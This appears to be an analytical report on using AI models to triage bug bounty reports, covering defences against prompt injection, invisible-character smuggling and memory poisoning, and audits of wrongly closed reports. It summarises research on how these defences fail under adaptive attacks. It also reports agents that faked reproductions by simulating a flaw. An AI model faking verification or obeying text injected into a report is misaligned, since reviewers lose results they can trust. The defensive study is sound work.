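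### A report's path through Elastic's system

Suppose a researcher reports that an ordinary user of Kibana, Elastic's program for charting data, can open another team's dashboard, and HackerOne's filter lets the report through. Elastic's software then starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated on a larger one) for this report alone. The machine starts from fixed rules, which protects against data poisoning, and shuts down after 30 minutes.

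Claude analyses the report without running any code. It must ask who could realistically use the flaw, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the flaw appears only under unusual settings. These questions counter the report's framing, because however dramatic it sounds, an administrator who is already allowed to open every dashboard gains nothing from the flaw, while an ordinary user does.

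Claude also uses the share of past reports that Elastic accepted for each type of flaw, and it requires stronger evidence where that share is low. Adding these acceptance rates improved accuracy more than any other change. However, a report of a genuine flaw also needs stronger evidence if Elastic's engineers usually reject reports of that type.

The second, separate run of Claude is meant to catch cases where the report's framing or injected text has skewed the first analysis. It checks, among other things, whether that analysis seems too generous for this type of flaw. But it reads the same report, so it is also exposed to any injected instructions.

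If the analysis recommends a test and the reviewer doesn't object, another machine installs the affected products and runs the researcher's steps in a sandbox with no internet connection, little memory and a five-minute limit. The machine is temporary, has no access to the archive of past reports and holds little worth stealing if hostile code escapes the sandbox. This isolation deals with the threats to Elastic's computers, such as the theft of keys.

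Both machines save their results to storage, and a separate program posts them on HackerOne for the engineer who decides. Only that program can post, so even a report that took complete control of Claude couldn't send a public message or a payment.

The analysis and its second review cost $0.50 to $1.15 per report, and a test adds $0.80 to $4.90. Building the system was the larger burden, since Elastic spent as much time on threats to it as on the logic for judging reports. None of the eight stages of analysis checks for duplicates, so HackerOne's filter or the engineer presumably makes that decision. We therefore also need to look at other companies' safeguards to see how a programme might protect a duplicate verdict.

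### Cleaning and marking the input

The simplest defence is to remove characters that people can't see, as HackerOne did after hidden text influenced its assistant Hai. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models on trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Depending on the model, they followed the instruction in 0.1% to 17% of cases without tools, and in 2% to 71% when they could run code.

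Most of these tests were easier for an attacker than real life, because the researcher's prompt told the model about the hidden text. When the prompt did not mention this text, the models followed the hidden instruction in at most 1.1% of cases without tools and 11% with them. The risk is therefore small for a model that only reads, and Elastic's decision to run no code during analysis probably also helps.

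Removing invisible characters takes little effort, but it can damage legitimate text. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services, notes that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales may turn into plain black flags. Graves warns that a crude filter can also break some Indian scripts. In a vulnerability report, the invisible characters may be the evidence, as they were in the report about Hai. A programme can avoid this loss by cleaning only the copy that goes to the model and keeping the original for its engineers.

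Developers can mark the report as untrusted data to counter instructions written in plain view. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases instead, because an attacker can always rephrase.

Marking does well in tests with fixed attacks but much worse when the attacker can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured attack success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and some of the defences that had seemed strongest let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases, because the adaptive tests used only 40, all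 from a subset already known to be vulnerable.

Attacking a live programme is harder than attacking a filter in these tests, because each attempt is a report submitted from an account, the answer may take days, and a rejected report can lose the account reputation points. Marking is still worth having because it requires almost no resources, but a programme shouldn't treat a good score on fixed attacks as evidence that its filter is safe.

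A stricter report form might reduce framing, which neither cleaning nor marking removes. *Narratives Mislead* describes a report showing that a user could change an account's email address without a password. A leading model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10. When a form separated the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the same model scored the flaw 4.2, closer to the published score.

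The researchers tried the form on only four reports, and for three of them the two published severity ratings disagreed, so it was hard to say which score was right. Honest reporters also have to do more work to fill in a form, and they may not know what to put in every field.

### Proof before a duplicate verdict

Nitu's rule at Splunk allows a duplicate verdict only with proof that the reports share a root cause and affected operation. If the tool can't supply that proof, the case stays incomplete instead of becoming what Nitu calls a "convenient negative verdict". The same principle applies to verdicts that a report is a false positive or that the customer's settings are at fault.

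The tool could close the online shop's June report about its invoice page as a duplicate of the March report only if it showed that the missing ownership check explains what happened in June. It can't show this, because the June customer never altered the web address. The June report would also stay open if the tool had no access to the code and couldn't establish either cause. Under this rule, a person has to review the report when the tool doesn't know enough to close it, whereas a filter that relies on resemblance may close it anyway.

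The rule gives engineers more work. Suppose 400 of the shop's 1,000 reports are real duplicates and the tool can prove that 300 of them are. Engineers then have to examine the other 100, which takes 50 hours at half an hour each. Nitu doesn't say how many cases stay incomplete at Splunk or how many false duplicates get past the rule.

The rule's weak point is that a model still judges whether the proof is good enough. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how well models check technical claims by giving them C and C++ code with notes in the style of an automated analysis tool, some of them false. Notes falsely claiming that the code contained a safety check lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes falsely claiming that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because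 the models looked for the check and found it.

A claim that a report duplicates an older one is rather like an assurance, because it implies that somebody is already dealing with the flaw. If models treat it as an assurance, they will examine it less carefully than a claim that something is wrong. Nobody has tested whether this happens in duplicate checks.

The defence that helped in the experiment was to send each note to the model in a separate request, check it against the code, and then show which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. Extra instructions to be careful didn't reliably help.

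Checklists can make a model's judgements less accurate. In a small pilot by Liu and Gao, a model judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly with no notes, but only five or six when it had to work through the tool's findings as a list. It called more of the code safe after completing the list. A programme that adopts Splunk's rule would therefore do well to check the root cause and the affected operation in separate requests, with the code available.

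### Second reviews

For code validation, Nitu has two AI reviewers work separately and compares their findings only after both have finished. If they can't resolve a disagreement, Nitu posts no verdict. The reviewers are different models where possible, and otherwise two isolated runs of the same model. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a system that searches code for vulnerabilities and uses one leading model as an independent check on another.

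How much a second review adds depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts a false duplicate with probability p, and let φ measure how closely their mistakes coincide, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both accept the same false duplicate is

p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10% and the mistakes are unrelated, both reviewers fail 1% of the time.

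Models' errors tend to be correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models from seven families. If one reviewer accepts a false duplicate 10% of the time, two reviewers would both accept it 2.9% of the time at the lower correlation and 4.5% at the higher. Both rates are better than a single reviewer's, but several times the 1% expected if the errors were independent.

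Adding more models helps little. Kohli estimated that nine models carried as much information as about two independent ones when judging how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their mistakes had been unrelated, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. A third of the questions came from the group on which people disagreed most, so agreement between models might be more reliable on plain technical facts.

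Both of Elastic's reviews run on Claude. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among models from the same developer or with the same basic design. They also coincide more among accurate models, so using two of the best doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Elastic's second review caught an error in 15% of cases, which shows that it is useful, but this figure doesn't measure how often both reviews made the same error.

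A second review takes little effort and does little harm as long as disagreement keeps the report open. The danger is that an engineer who sees two matching verdicts may take them for independent opinions.

### Reproduction

A test on the real software is the best evidence that a flaw exists, because the wording of a report cannot make harmless steps expose another user's invoice. At Elastic, about half of the attempts to reproduce a reported flaw confirm it. Many of the others fail because the researcher used an old version or the behaviour was intended.

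Elastic gives conflicting figures for the share of reports it reproduces. One is about 30% of all reports. The other is about 40% of those that pass the analysis, which is about 12% of all reports because only about 30% pass.

A failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The table shows how often AI agents reproduced flaws already known to be real. The last column gives the chance that a reported flaw is real despite a failed test, assuming that it seemed equally likely to be real or not beforehand and that an agent never confirms a flaw that doesn't exist. If r is the share of real flaws that the agent can reproduce, that chance is (1 − r) / (2 − r).

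| Test | What the agent started with | Reproduced | Chance the flaw is real after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: 1,507 flaws in open-source programs | The source code and a short description | 88% | 10% |
| *Patch-to-PoC* (2026): 100 flaws in Linux | The patch for the flaw | 47–56% | 31–35% |
| He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBench*: 30 flaws in connected devices | A catalogue number | 5% | 49% |

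The last test was by far the hardest because the agents had to find the device's software and get it running on a different computer, so a failure there reveals almost nothing about the flaw. A company testing its own product already has the software ready, which puts it in a position closer to Microsoft's. Vague reports still cause trouble in that position. Among Microsoft's failures in which the system examined the wrong part of the code, 82% had a description that named no file or function.

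Agents also struggle to reproduce flaws behind a login, such as the one involving the shop's invoices. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agents on 80 real flaws in web software. The agents did well on flaws in simple program libraries, but they consistently failed when reproducing a flaw required several connected services and a logged-in user, and they did poorly when information was missing.

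Agents can also falsely confirm flaws. In 45% of the runs by He and colleagues, the agent built a simulation of the flaw when it couldn't run the real device software. Such a simulation shows the flaw because it was written to contain it. The researchers gave no credit for these simulations, and a programme should also require proof that the real product was running.

Even a perfect test wouldn't show whether a flaw is new. It would reproduce both of the shop's invoice flaws, since both are real. To tell them apart by testing, somebody would have to fix the March flaw and then try the steps in the June report again.

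Each attempt in *Patch-to-PoC* took tens of minutes and cost a few dollars, so expense is no longer the main obstacle. A programme could afford to test many more reports than it does, provided it treats a failed attempt as "not confirmed" and leaves the report open for a person to review.

### Keeping reports apart

Elastic gives every report a new machine. Nitu limits each session to three tickets, which makes it easier to notice when a detail from one report appears in the verdict on another. Both also prevent the filter from learning without supervision.

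The drawback is that the filter repeats its mistakes until somebody changes the rules. ZeroPath's assistant, which Gurcaglar describes, instead stores each correction a person makes and applies it to later, similar reports. Engineers then don't have to correct the same mistake every week. But if an engineer wrongly marks the June invoice report as a duplicate, the assistant may do the same to later reports of that flaw, even ones that describe it better.

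Attackers can also target an agent's stored memory. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that keep memory between tasks. They were 91% to 97% accurate on clean tasks, but showed corrupted behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases when an attacker had planted material in their memory. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this vulnerability. Planted material did more harm when it came through tools or other agents than when it came from the user. Memory that kept texts whole was more vulnerable than memory that split or summarised them.

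*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that defences against prompt injection only partly protect an agent's memory from poisoning. It also found that storing and recalling more makes an agent better at long tasks but easier to poison. ZeroPath's assistant at least stores corrections from the company's own staff, who are harder to deceive in bulk than an automatic process.

A duplicate check cannot fully isolate reports from each other, because it has to read older ones. Elastic's fresh machines would not protect against misleading text in an older report. A programme can reduce this risk by comparing each new report only with those a person has already examined, but it would then miss duplicates of reports still in the queue.

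### Limiting what the filter can do

David C advises developers to assume that a model can be confused and to limit the damage if it is. He passes on the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who reports a bug in Cline can't publish a new version of it. If Cline's issue-sorting agent had been under the same limit, it could not have endangered the release keys.

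Elastic's design comes close to this rule, since Claude can't act outside its machine and the separate program holds the HackerOne key. However, Elastic states several times that the key never leaves that program, but when it explains why it uses two machines, it says the analysis environment has access to the key. Gurcaglar reports similar limits at ZeroPath, where the assistant can't run system commands while it handles outside reports, and a person approves anything that leaves the programme.

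A filter that checks for duplicates can't follow the rule completely, because it needs to read confidential reports that the sender of the new one may not see. The programme must therefore control the filter's output. If a filter also writes to researchers, as HackerOne's does, a manipulated reply could in principle reveal an unfixed flaw that someone else reported.

Ordinary software is good at preventing a model from leaking secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker. Over more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before it reached the user, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

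Such a check works because the developer knows what the secret looks like. A false duplicate looks exactly like a correct one. The filter is supposed to be able to answer "duplicate", so no limit on its powers forbids the answer, and to find out whether it is true somebody has to compare the two flaws again. **Taking away the filter's keys prevents theft and sabotage, but it does not prevent a wrong label.**

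Code can still restrict when the label takes effect, as it did in Canale's simulation of alert sorting. For example, code can keep a report open if the tool has given no root cause, or if the original report is already resolved. But it can only check that the tool has filled in a root cause, not that the cause is right.

David C also recommends logging enough to notice an attack in progress, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, because attackers usually need several attempts. These logs would contain many descriptions of unfixed flaws, so the programme would need to protect them too.

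### The person who decides

Elastic relies on its engineers to catch whatever gets past the other defences. It argues that the system's accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety" because a person reviews every report before anything leaves the company. That would be true if the engineers judged each report as well with the model's advice as without it.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts each sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts worked alone, while others saw the verdicts and reasoning of Microsoft's AI agent. The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono introduced errors by changing some verdicts and giving plausible reasons for them.

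When the agent wrongly called a dangerous email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the danger 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email dangerous, seeing the verdict made no significant difference. Analysts checked verdicts that an email was dangerous but tended to accept verdicts that it was harmless, much as the models did in the code experiment by Liu and Gao.

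The analysts already knew that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct, so it was reasonable to trust it. Bono, who works at Microsoft, concludes that human review of such emails adds little and that the agent may as well close them itself. Yet analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict caught 54% of the threats it had labelled harmless, all of which automatic closure would have missed.

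When a model recommends rejecting a vulnerability report or marking it as a duplicate, the engineer will probably check the report less carefully, though how much less is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface design and whether people are accountable for their decisions. Reading a vulnerability report takes longer than reading an email, which might make people either more careful or more willing to accept a summary.

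The damage also depends on what the engineer reads. Elastic designed its internal comment so that an engineer can accept or overrule the assessment from the comment alone. If Claude left out that the June customer had not altered the web address, an engineer who read only the comment could not notice the omission. Nitu tries to prevent this by showing the evidence and any gaps in it beside the verdict, which helps when the tool has recognised the gap.

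A stronger safeguard is to have people judge before they see the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 7% isn't comparable to Bono's 46%, because it counts all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

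Elastic already applies this principle to Claude, whose second run must assess the report before it is given the first run's conclusion, but not to the engineer. Asking engineers to read each report and note a provisional decision before opening the comment would give them some protection, but would take up much of the half-hour or more per report that the system was built to save.

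## How can a programme find real vulnerabilities that its filter has closed?

Some errors will get past every safeguard that comes before a verdict, so a programme also has to search the reports it has closed. A filter can wrongly close many reports of genuine flaws even when it agrees well with people's past decisions, a useful test that companies often use to judge filters.

### What an agreement score leaves out

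Elastic has published the most detailed account of such a test. Its engineers ran their system on past reports and compared each recommendation with what a person had decided at the time. They started with a stratified sample of 300 reports, drawn so that each group of reports was represented. They studied every mistake, added rules to prevent it and ran the system again. Over five rounds, accuracy on the sample rose from 75% to 84%, and precision rose from 52% to 68%. Precision presumably means the share of reports the system recommended accepting that people had also accepted.

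The engineers then ran the system on the full archive of 3,317 reports and found mistakes that had not shown up in the sample. The system was too strict about cross-site scripting and accepted too many reports of injection flaws, in which a program runs an attacker's input as a command. Reports about access control, such as the online shop's missing ownership check, remained the hardest to judge.

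A pattern like this is easy to miss in a sample of 300. Suppose genuine reports of cross-site scripting make up 2% of the archive. The sample would contain about six of them and the archive about 66. If the system wrongly rejects a third of these reports, the sample would include about two errors, which could be chance, but the archive would include about 22, which would be hard to explain that way.

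Elastic's main result is that the system agreed with people on 85% of 764 past reports. Elastic doesn't say whether its engineers had also used those reports to write the rules. They may well have, since they calibrated the system on the whole archive, and in that case it would do somewhat worse on new reports. Elastic also writes that the remaining 15% go straight to the people best equipped to assess them, but the system can't pick out those reports in advance, because nobody knows it disagrees with a person until that person has decided.

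These results don't include the share of genuine flaws that the system rejects. Accuracy and precision aren't enough to calculate it, because it also depends on how many reports were genuine. Each row below fits the final results on the 300-report sample, which were 84% accuracy and 68% precision.

| Genuine reports among the 300 | Genuine reports wrongly rejected | Share of genuine reports lost |
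|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37 | 62% |
| 75 | 24 | 32% |
| 90 | 11 | 12% |

Past human decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging a filter. Lawyers have studied this problem because they must search huge collections for documents relevant to a case. Oehrle, in *Retrospective and Prospective Statistical Sampling in Legal Discovery*, notes that when several people review the same documents, they disagree to an astonishing extent. If an engineer once rejected a report of a genuine flaw, a filter scored on its agreement with past decisions loses a point for recognising that flaw.

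Lee writes that HackerOne's agents match or beat human analysts on simple verdicts. To show that an agent beats the analysts, HackerOne must check both against some better judgement, but Lee doesn't say whose. When people ask whether Splunk can claim 99% confidence in its tool, Nitu replies, "confidence in what?" Nitu instead tracks changed verdicts, reopened cases, missing evidence and incorrect duplicate matches. These are better signs of trouble than a single score, though Nitu has published no figures for them.

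### Counting the flaws that a filter loses

Even if very few of a filter's closures are wrong, it can still lose a large share of the genuine flaws. In the shop example, only five of the platform filter's 500 closures (1%) were wrong, but those five were 10% of the 50 genuine flaws.

Oehrle gives a similar example with a sample of 800 documents, 120 of them relevant. A search has missed 40 of the relevant documents, which is a third of them. As a share of the whole sample, the same 40 documents are only 5%, which sounds tolerable.

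To calculate the share of genuine flaws lost, a programme needs an accurate count of the genuine flaws it kept as well as an estimate of those it closed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns lawyers that if they sample only the discarded documents, they can overestimate how much of the relevant material they found. Likewise, if the shop assumed that 90 of its open reports were genuine when only 45 were, it would put its loss at about 5% instead of 10%. It should therefore count a flaw as genuine only after an engineer has confirmed it.

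### Rechecking a random sample

A programme could recheck a random sample of the reports its filter closed automatically and count the real vulnerabilities. Lawyers use the same method, called an elusion test, to estimate how many relevant documents a search has missed. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which the court found this test reasonable and proportional. HackerOne measures its agents against human analysts, which may involve a similar check, but Lee gives neither the method nor an error rate.

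A customer could do this without waiting for HackerOne, because programmes can reopen any closed report. Elastic, for example, could check the reports that never reach its own system.

Suppose a programme has 5,000 automatically closed reports, and its engineers recheck 300 at random and find no errors. If a share p of all closures were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

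p ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%

The programme can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of its closures are wrong. When no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, drug researchers use the same rule and divide three by the number of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that such a result doesn't show that the drug never causes the side effect.

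Even at 1%, about 50 of the 5,000 closures could be wrong. If those 50 reports each described a different genuine flaw, and the programme had confirmed 150 other flaws in the same period, it could have missed a quarter of the genuine flaws reported to it. If the engineers had found three errors in their sample instead of none, the best estimate would be 50 wrong closures, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 145.

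At half an hour per report, 300 rechecks take 150 hours. To lower the upper limit from 50 errors to five, the engineers would have to recheck about 2,250 reports without finding an error, which would take over 1,100 hours. Few programmes would spend that much time, because they adopted a filter to avoid reading these reports.

The calculation also assumes that the engineers notice every wrong closure they recheck. If they missed as many as the analysts in Bono's email experiment, a clean sample would allow about 93 wrong closures when the engineers saw the filter's verdict and about 60 when they didn't. These numbers are only illustrative because sorting emails is a different task, but they suggest that a programme should hide the filter's verdict until the engineer has reached their own.

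Oehrle argues that people also judge better in a small sample than in a full review. A company can give the work to its most knowledgeable staff, who are less likely to tire and can examine each disagreement separately. Sometimes this shows that the original verdict was right.

Random sampling is much less useful for detecting a deliberate attack on one report. A sample of 300 out of 5,000 has only a 6% chance of including any particular report. If an attacker had caused ten false duplicates, the sample would miss all of them 54% of the time. Sampling each month's closures would not improve the odds for an old report, because a report is eligible only in the month it was closed. A sample with no wrong closures helps show how often the filter makes ordinary mistakes, but it is almost no evidence that nobody has suppressed a particular finding.

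### Searching where a sample is likely to miss

Other checks can point engineers to the closures that are most likely to be wrong, or that would do the most harm if they were. Companies already do parts of this work, but using it to audit automatic closures is still largely a proposal.

| Check | Documented practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck by severity and component | Elastic compared errors across types of flaw in its archive | Recheck more live closures where a mistake would be most serious |
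| Compare after the fix | HackerOne has a retesting stage for fixed flaws | Also try the steps in every report closed as a duplicate of that flaw |
| Plant test reports | No published example in a live queue | Submit reports of known flaws and see whether the filter closes them |
| Re-run old closures | Elastic ran its system on past reports | Use a different model and send disagreements to engineers |
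| Keep records | Elastic and Nitu keep evidence and reasons with each assessment | Save everything needed to repeat the decision |

**Severity and component.** Suppose 100 of the 5,000 closures concern serious flaws in the login or payment systems. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of them. The engineers could instead recheck all 100 and draw the other 200 from the remaining 4,900, which would still give each of those a 4% chance of being rechecked. The programme must then calculate the error rate for each group separately and weight it by the group's size, or the critical reports would distort the overall estimate.

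Reports are scored after the duplicate check, so one closed as a duplicate may have only the reporter's own severity rating. It is therefore safer to choose reports by affected component as well as severity, and to include every report about login or payments, even if it sounds minor.

**Retesting after the fix.** A later report is a duplicate only if the fix for the original also removes the flaw that the later report describes. After the fix, an engineer can check this by following the steps in the later report. For example, if the steps in the June report still show a stranger's invoice after the March fix, the June report was not a duplicate. Bugcrowd treats any flaw that remains after a broad fix as a new vulnerability that deserves its own reward.

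The result doesn't depend on how the filter reached its verdict. Even if someone had manipulated the filter, the June flaw would still be there after the March fix. The engineer also already has the software ready, because someone has to retest the original. HackerOne moves a report back to an earlier stage if a retest doesn't confirm the fix, and a programme could reopen a duplicate on the same grounds.

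But the check has to wait until the original is fixed, and it never happens if the programme has decided not to fix it. The check can also miss intermittent flaws, like the one reported in June. If the server sent the wrong page once in 20 attempts on average, an engineer who tried 20 times would still have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. For such a flaw, the engineer would do better to check whether the code changes could have affected the reported cause.

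**Planted reports.** A programme could test its filter with reports of flaws that its engineers know to be genuine. The flaws need to be absent from the filter's archive, such as those the company's own testers have just found, because the filter would be right to close a resubmitted report as a duplicate. Some should resemble an older report but have a different root cause, as the June report does. The programme should also include a few true duplicates, because a filter that never closed anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

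This test directly measures the share of genuine flaws lost. If a programme planted 60 reports of new flaws and all of them stayed open, the upper limit on that share would be 3 / 60, or 5%, by the rule of three. In the earlier example, 300 clean rechecks were compatible with a loss of 25%. But the 5% limit applies only to flaws like those in the planted reports, and the staff who write these reports will probably describe the flaws more clearly than many outside reporters would.

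Planted reports might be treated better than a newcomer's report if they all came from trusted accounts. If they stayed in the archive, the filter could later match a real report with one of them. A less disruptive test would run a private copy of the filter on past reports of confirmed new flaws, giving it only the archive as it stood on the day each report arrived. This would check the filter's duplicate verdicts, but not the rest of the live queue.

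The closest published practice is at HackerOne (2026), which includes its AI agents in its own bug bounty, so outside researchers can report weaknesses in them. This is a good way to discover new kinds of manipulation, but it doesn't measure how many genuine reports the agents wrongly close in ordinary use.

A programme can recheck closed reports with a different model, which has a better chance of finding the filter's consistent mistakes, although models share many errors. Running the same filter again reveals little. Oehrle points out that a consistent process will repeat its earlier result. Language models aren't fully consistent, so a second run can expose a verdict that was close to chance by changing it, but it won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

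Suppose 50 of the 5,000 closures are wrong, and a second model flags 30 of them along with 4% of the correct closures, which is 198. Engineers then have 228 reports to read and will find 30 errors if they judge every report correctly. A random sample of 228 would contain only two or three errors. The second model still misses 20 errors, so the programme should also sample the unflagged closures.

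Running all 5,000 reports again would be fairly cheap. At the $0.50 to $1.15 that Elastic pays to analyse each report, it would cost between $2,500 and $5,750, plus the engineers' time. A programme could repeat this whenever a much better model became available. It could also search its closed reports each time it confirmed a flaw or suffered a break-in, to see whether somebody had already reported the flaw involved.

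All these checks depend on the records the programme has kept. Elastic posts an internal comment on each report, which also serves as its main record of the assessment. HackerOne recommends linking a duplicate to its original for accountability. NHIMG, a group that publishes advice on identity security, also recommends recording the affected version, the code change that fixed the flaw and the evidence that the fix worked.

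To investigate a false duplicate, engineers also need the original submission with its attachments, the exact text the model received, the older reports the search retrieved, and the versions of the model and its instructions. A summary may leave out the detail that would show the verdict was wrong.

The model's stated reasons are useful but may not show what influenced its verdict. If engineers have the original inputs, they can remove a suspicious passage or an older report and see whether the verdict changes. Similarly, Oehrle argues that if people can't trace why a search misclassified a document, they can't correct the rule behind the mistake and can only make the whole search broader or narrower.

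According to HackerOne's guide to its suggestion tool, customers can read the tool's reasoning but researchers can't. Companies have good reason to withhold it, since it may describe somebody else's unfixed flaw, but this prevents the reporter from checking the comparison.

### Appeals, and what silence means

A researcher who disagrees with an automatic closure on HackerOne can send the report back to a person by commenting on it. Lee calls such feedback one of the biggest drivers of the agents' improved accuracy. But it comes from people who objected, so it can't reveal much about mistakes that nobody contested. Lee doesn't say how many researchers comment or how many closures HackerOne then reverses.

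One of the few published reopening rates comes from Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, and concerns ordinary bug reports. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes how an AI agent gathered evidence on whether each issue in the project's backlog could be closed. The agent couldn't close issues during this review, so the project's maintainers read its findings and made the decisions.

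Between 10 August and 4 September 2026, the project closed 1,462 issues, including some outside the review. It labelled 278 of them duplicates. A comment on each eligible issue explained that people could ask to reopen it within 14 days. Anyone who had opened the issue, or commented on it before it was closed, could reopen it automatically by giving a reason. By 4 September, people had reopened three of the 1,462 issues, or 0.2%.

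Most of the decisions may have been right, as Hernanz infers from this figure, but the figure is weak evidence for that. The 14 days had not yet passed for any issue closed after 21 August. Many of the issues were also old, and the people who filed them may have changed jobs or stopped using Next.js. Reopening was automatic for people already involved, so the three reopened issues show only that somebody disagreed.

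The number of wrong closures behind three reopenings depends on how often people object. If one in ten people with a wrongly closed issue asks to reopen it, three justified requests suggest about 30 wrong closures. If only one in 50 asks, they suggest 150, or about a tenth of all closures.

The project's own history shows that a report can be valid even if nobody has commented on it for a long time. In January 2025, the project began closing issues that had been inactive for two years, after a grace period. It later shortened the two years to 18 months. Hernanz concedes that this closed some reports the project should have kept, including ones that described real bugs.

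Since the review, Next.js has let agents close the clearest cases without a maintainer, starting with up to 25 a week. If the first agent is at least 80% confident, a second looks for evidence that the issue should stay open, and both must recommend closure. A reopening rate for these cases would be more useful to a programme that closes reports automatically, though they would still be public bug reports.

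Someone who reports a vulnerability has a stronger reason to object to its closure than someone who files a GitHub issue, because money may depend on it. But the report is private, so often only the reporter can object, whereas anyone with the same bug may see a closed GitHub issue and explain why it still matters.

HackerOne's formal mediation covers disputes over duplicates. After a request, the platform asks the programme to try to resolve the matter within three business days. HackerOne may compensate a researcher from its Make It Right Fund if it finds that a report was mishandled. But its mediators can no longer give outside researchers access to an original report. An older TechTarget article describes researchers' complaints that mediation rarely favoured them.

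Some programmes give researchers more opportunity to respond after a report is closed. Google still reads and answers updates on closed reports, and asks researchers who think it has made a mistake to explain why. Under HackenProof's *Policy on Re-Evaluation of Closed Reports*, the bounty for an "informative" report cannot be reconsidered once more than three months have passed since closure. A time limit on payment is understandable, but the flaw may still work after the limit, when the researcher has less reason to point it out.

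A researcher may also stay silent because she believes the "duplicate" label and assumes somebody is already fixing the flaw. Others will decide that arguing isn't worth their time. Ellis warns that the next person to find the flaw might not be the type to report it.

A programme can make it easier to object without revealing the original report. Once developers have fixed the vulnerability in that report, the programme could ask everyone whose report was closed as a duplicate of it to try their steps again. Google already invites researchers to verify fixes and report any remaining problem, so inviting people who sent duplicates would be a small step. The shop's June customer could answer without knowing anything about the March report. If she didn't reply, the shop would still have to try her steps itself.

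## Should a model be allowed to close a report without a person?

A programme that lets its filter close reports has to look for mistakes afterwards, and appeals will reveal only some of them. It could instead require a person to decide whether to close each report. HackerOne and Elastic have taken opposite positions, and both have good reasons.

### The positions

HackerOne argues that if a model handles spam and obvious duplicates at least as accurately as a person, an analyst who closes them by hand takes time away from harder reports without improving safety. Lee writes that the agents match or beat analysts on these verdicts, which frees analysts to handle complex reports and direct the agents.

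HackerOne's results are consistent with this. In October 2026 it moved about 2.4 times as many reports towards a verdict as a year earlier, roughly keeping pace with the growth in submissions. It also assessed new reports faster than at any other time in the past year. But HackerOne had hired more analysts and started verifying researchers' identities over the same months, so these figures don't isolate the effect of automatic closure.

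Elastic doesn't let its model close reports and tells other companies not to be comfortable with the idea either. The best argument for this position is that a person can decide quickly once a model has done most of the reading. Elastic wants its engineers to decide in minutes. If each decision took five minutes, the 1,390 reports from the first half of 2026 would have needed about 116 hours, or four and a half hours a week. The engineers contribute their knowledge of how customers use the products, which is valuable because the model's assessments tend to differ from theirs when a flaw's danger depends on a customer's settings.

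At the same five minutes per report, Microsoft would spend over 830 hours a month on 10,000 reports, which is the work of about five full-time engineers. Elastic's rule is therefore easier to follow for a company of Elastic's size.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took a similar view in July 2025. It didn't use AI to filter reports because a filter might reject genuine ones, according to *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025). This is weak evidence of what Mozilla would choose now, because it predates the surge of 2026.

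Ellis still believes that a real vulnerability should never be dismissed from a queue, because missing a flaw is worse than wasting an hour. But Ellis also thinks that queues run on this principle need more skilled people than are now available.

Ellis also points out that obvious junk is quick to close, while reports that look real can take an hour to disprove. This complicates HackerOne's case. If a programme receives 1,000 obviously worthless reports that take two minutes each and 100 plausible but mistaken ones that take an hour each, a model that closes all the obvious ones saves about 33 hours of work and leaves 100 hours. To save most of the time, the programme would also have to let the model close plausible reports, which it is more likely to get wrong.

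People who work on open-source software have discussed the same flood on oss-security, a public mailing list about security flaws. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley asked there whether a flaw found with a language model was still worth keeping secret until its fix was ready, since others could easily find it too. If Stanley is right that others can easily find such flaws, one described in a wrongly closed report won't stay unknown for long.

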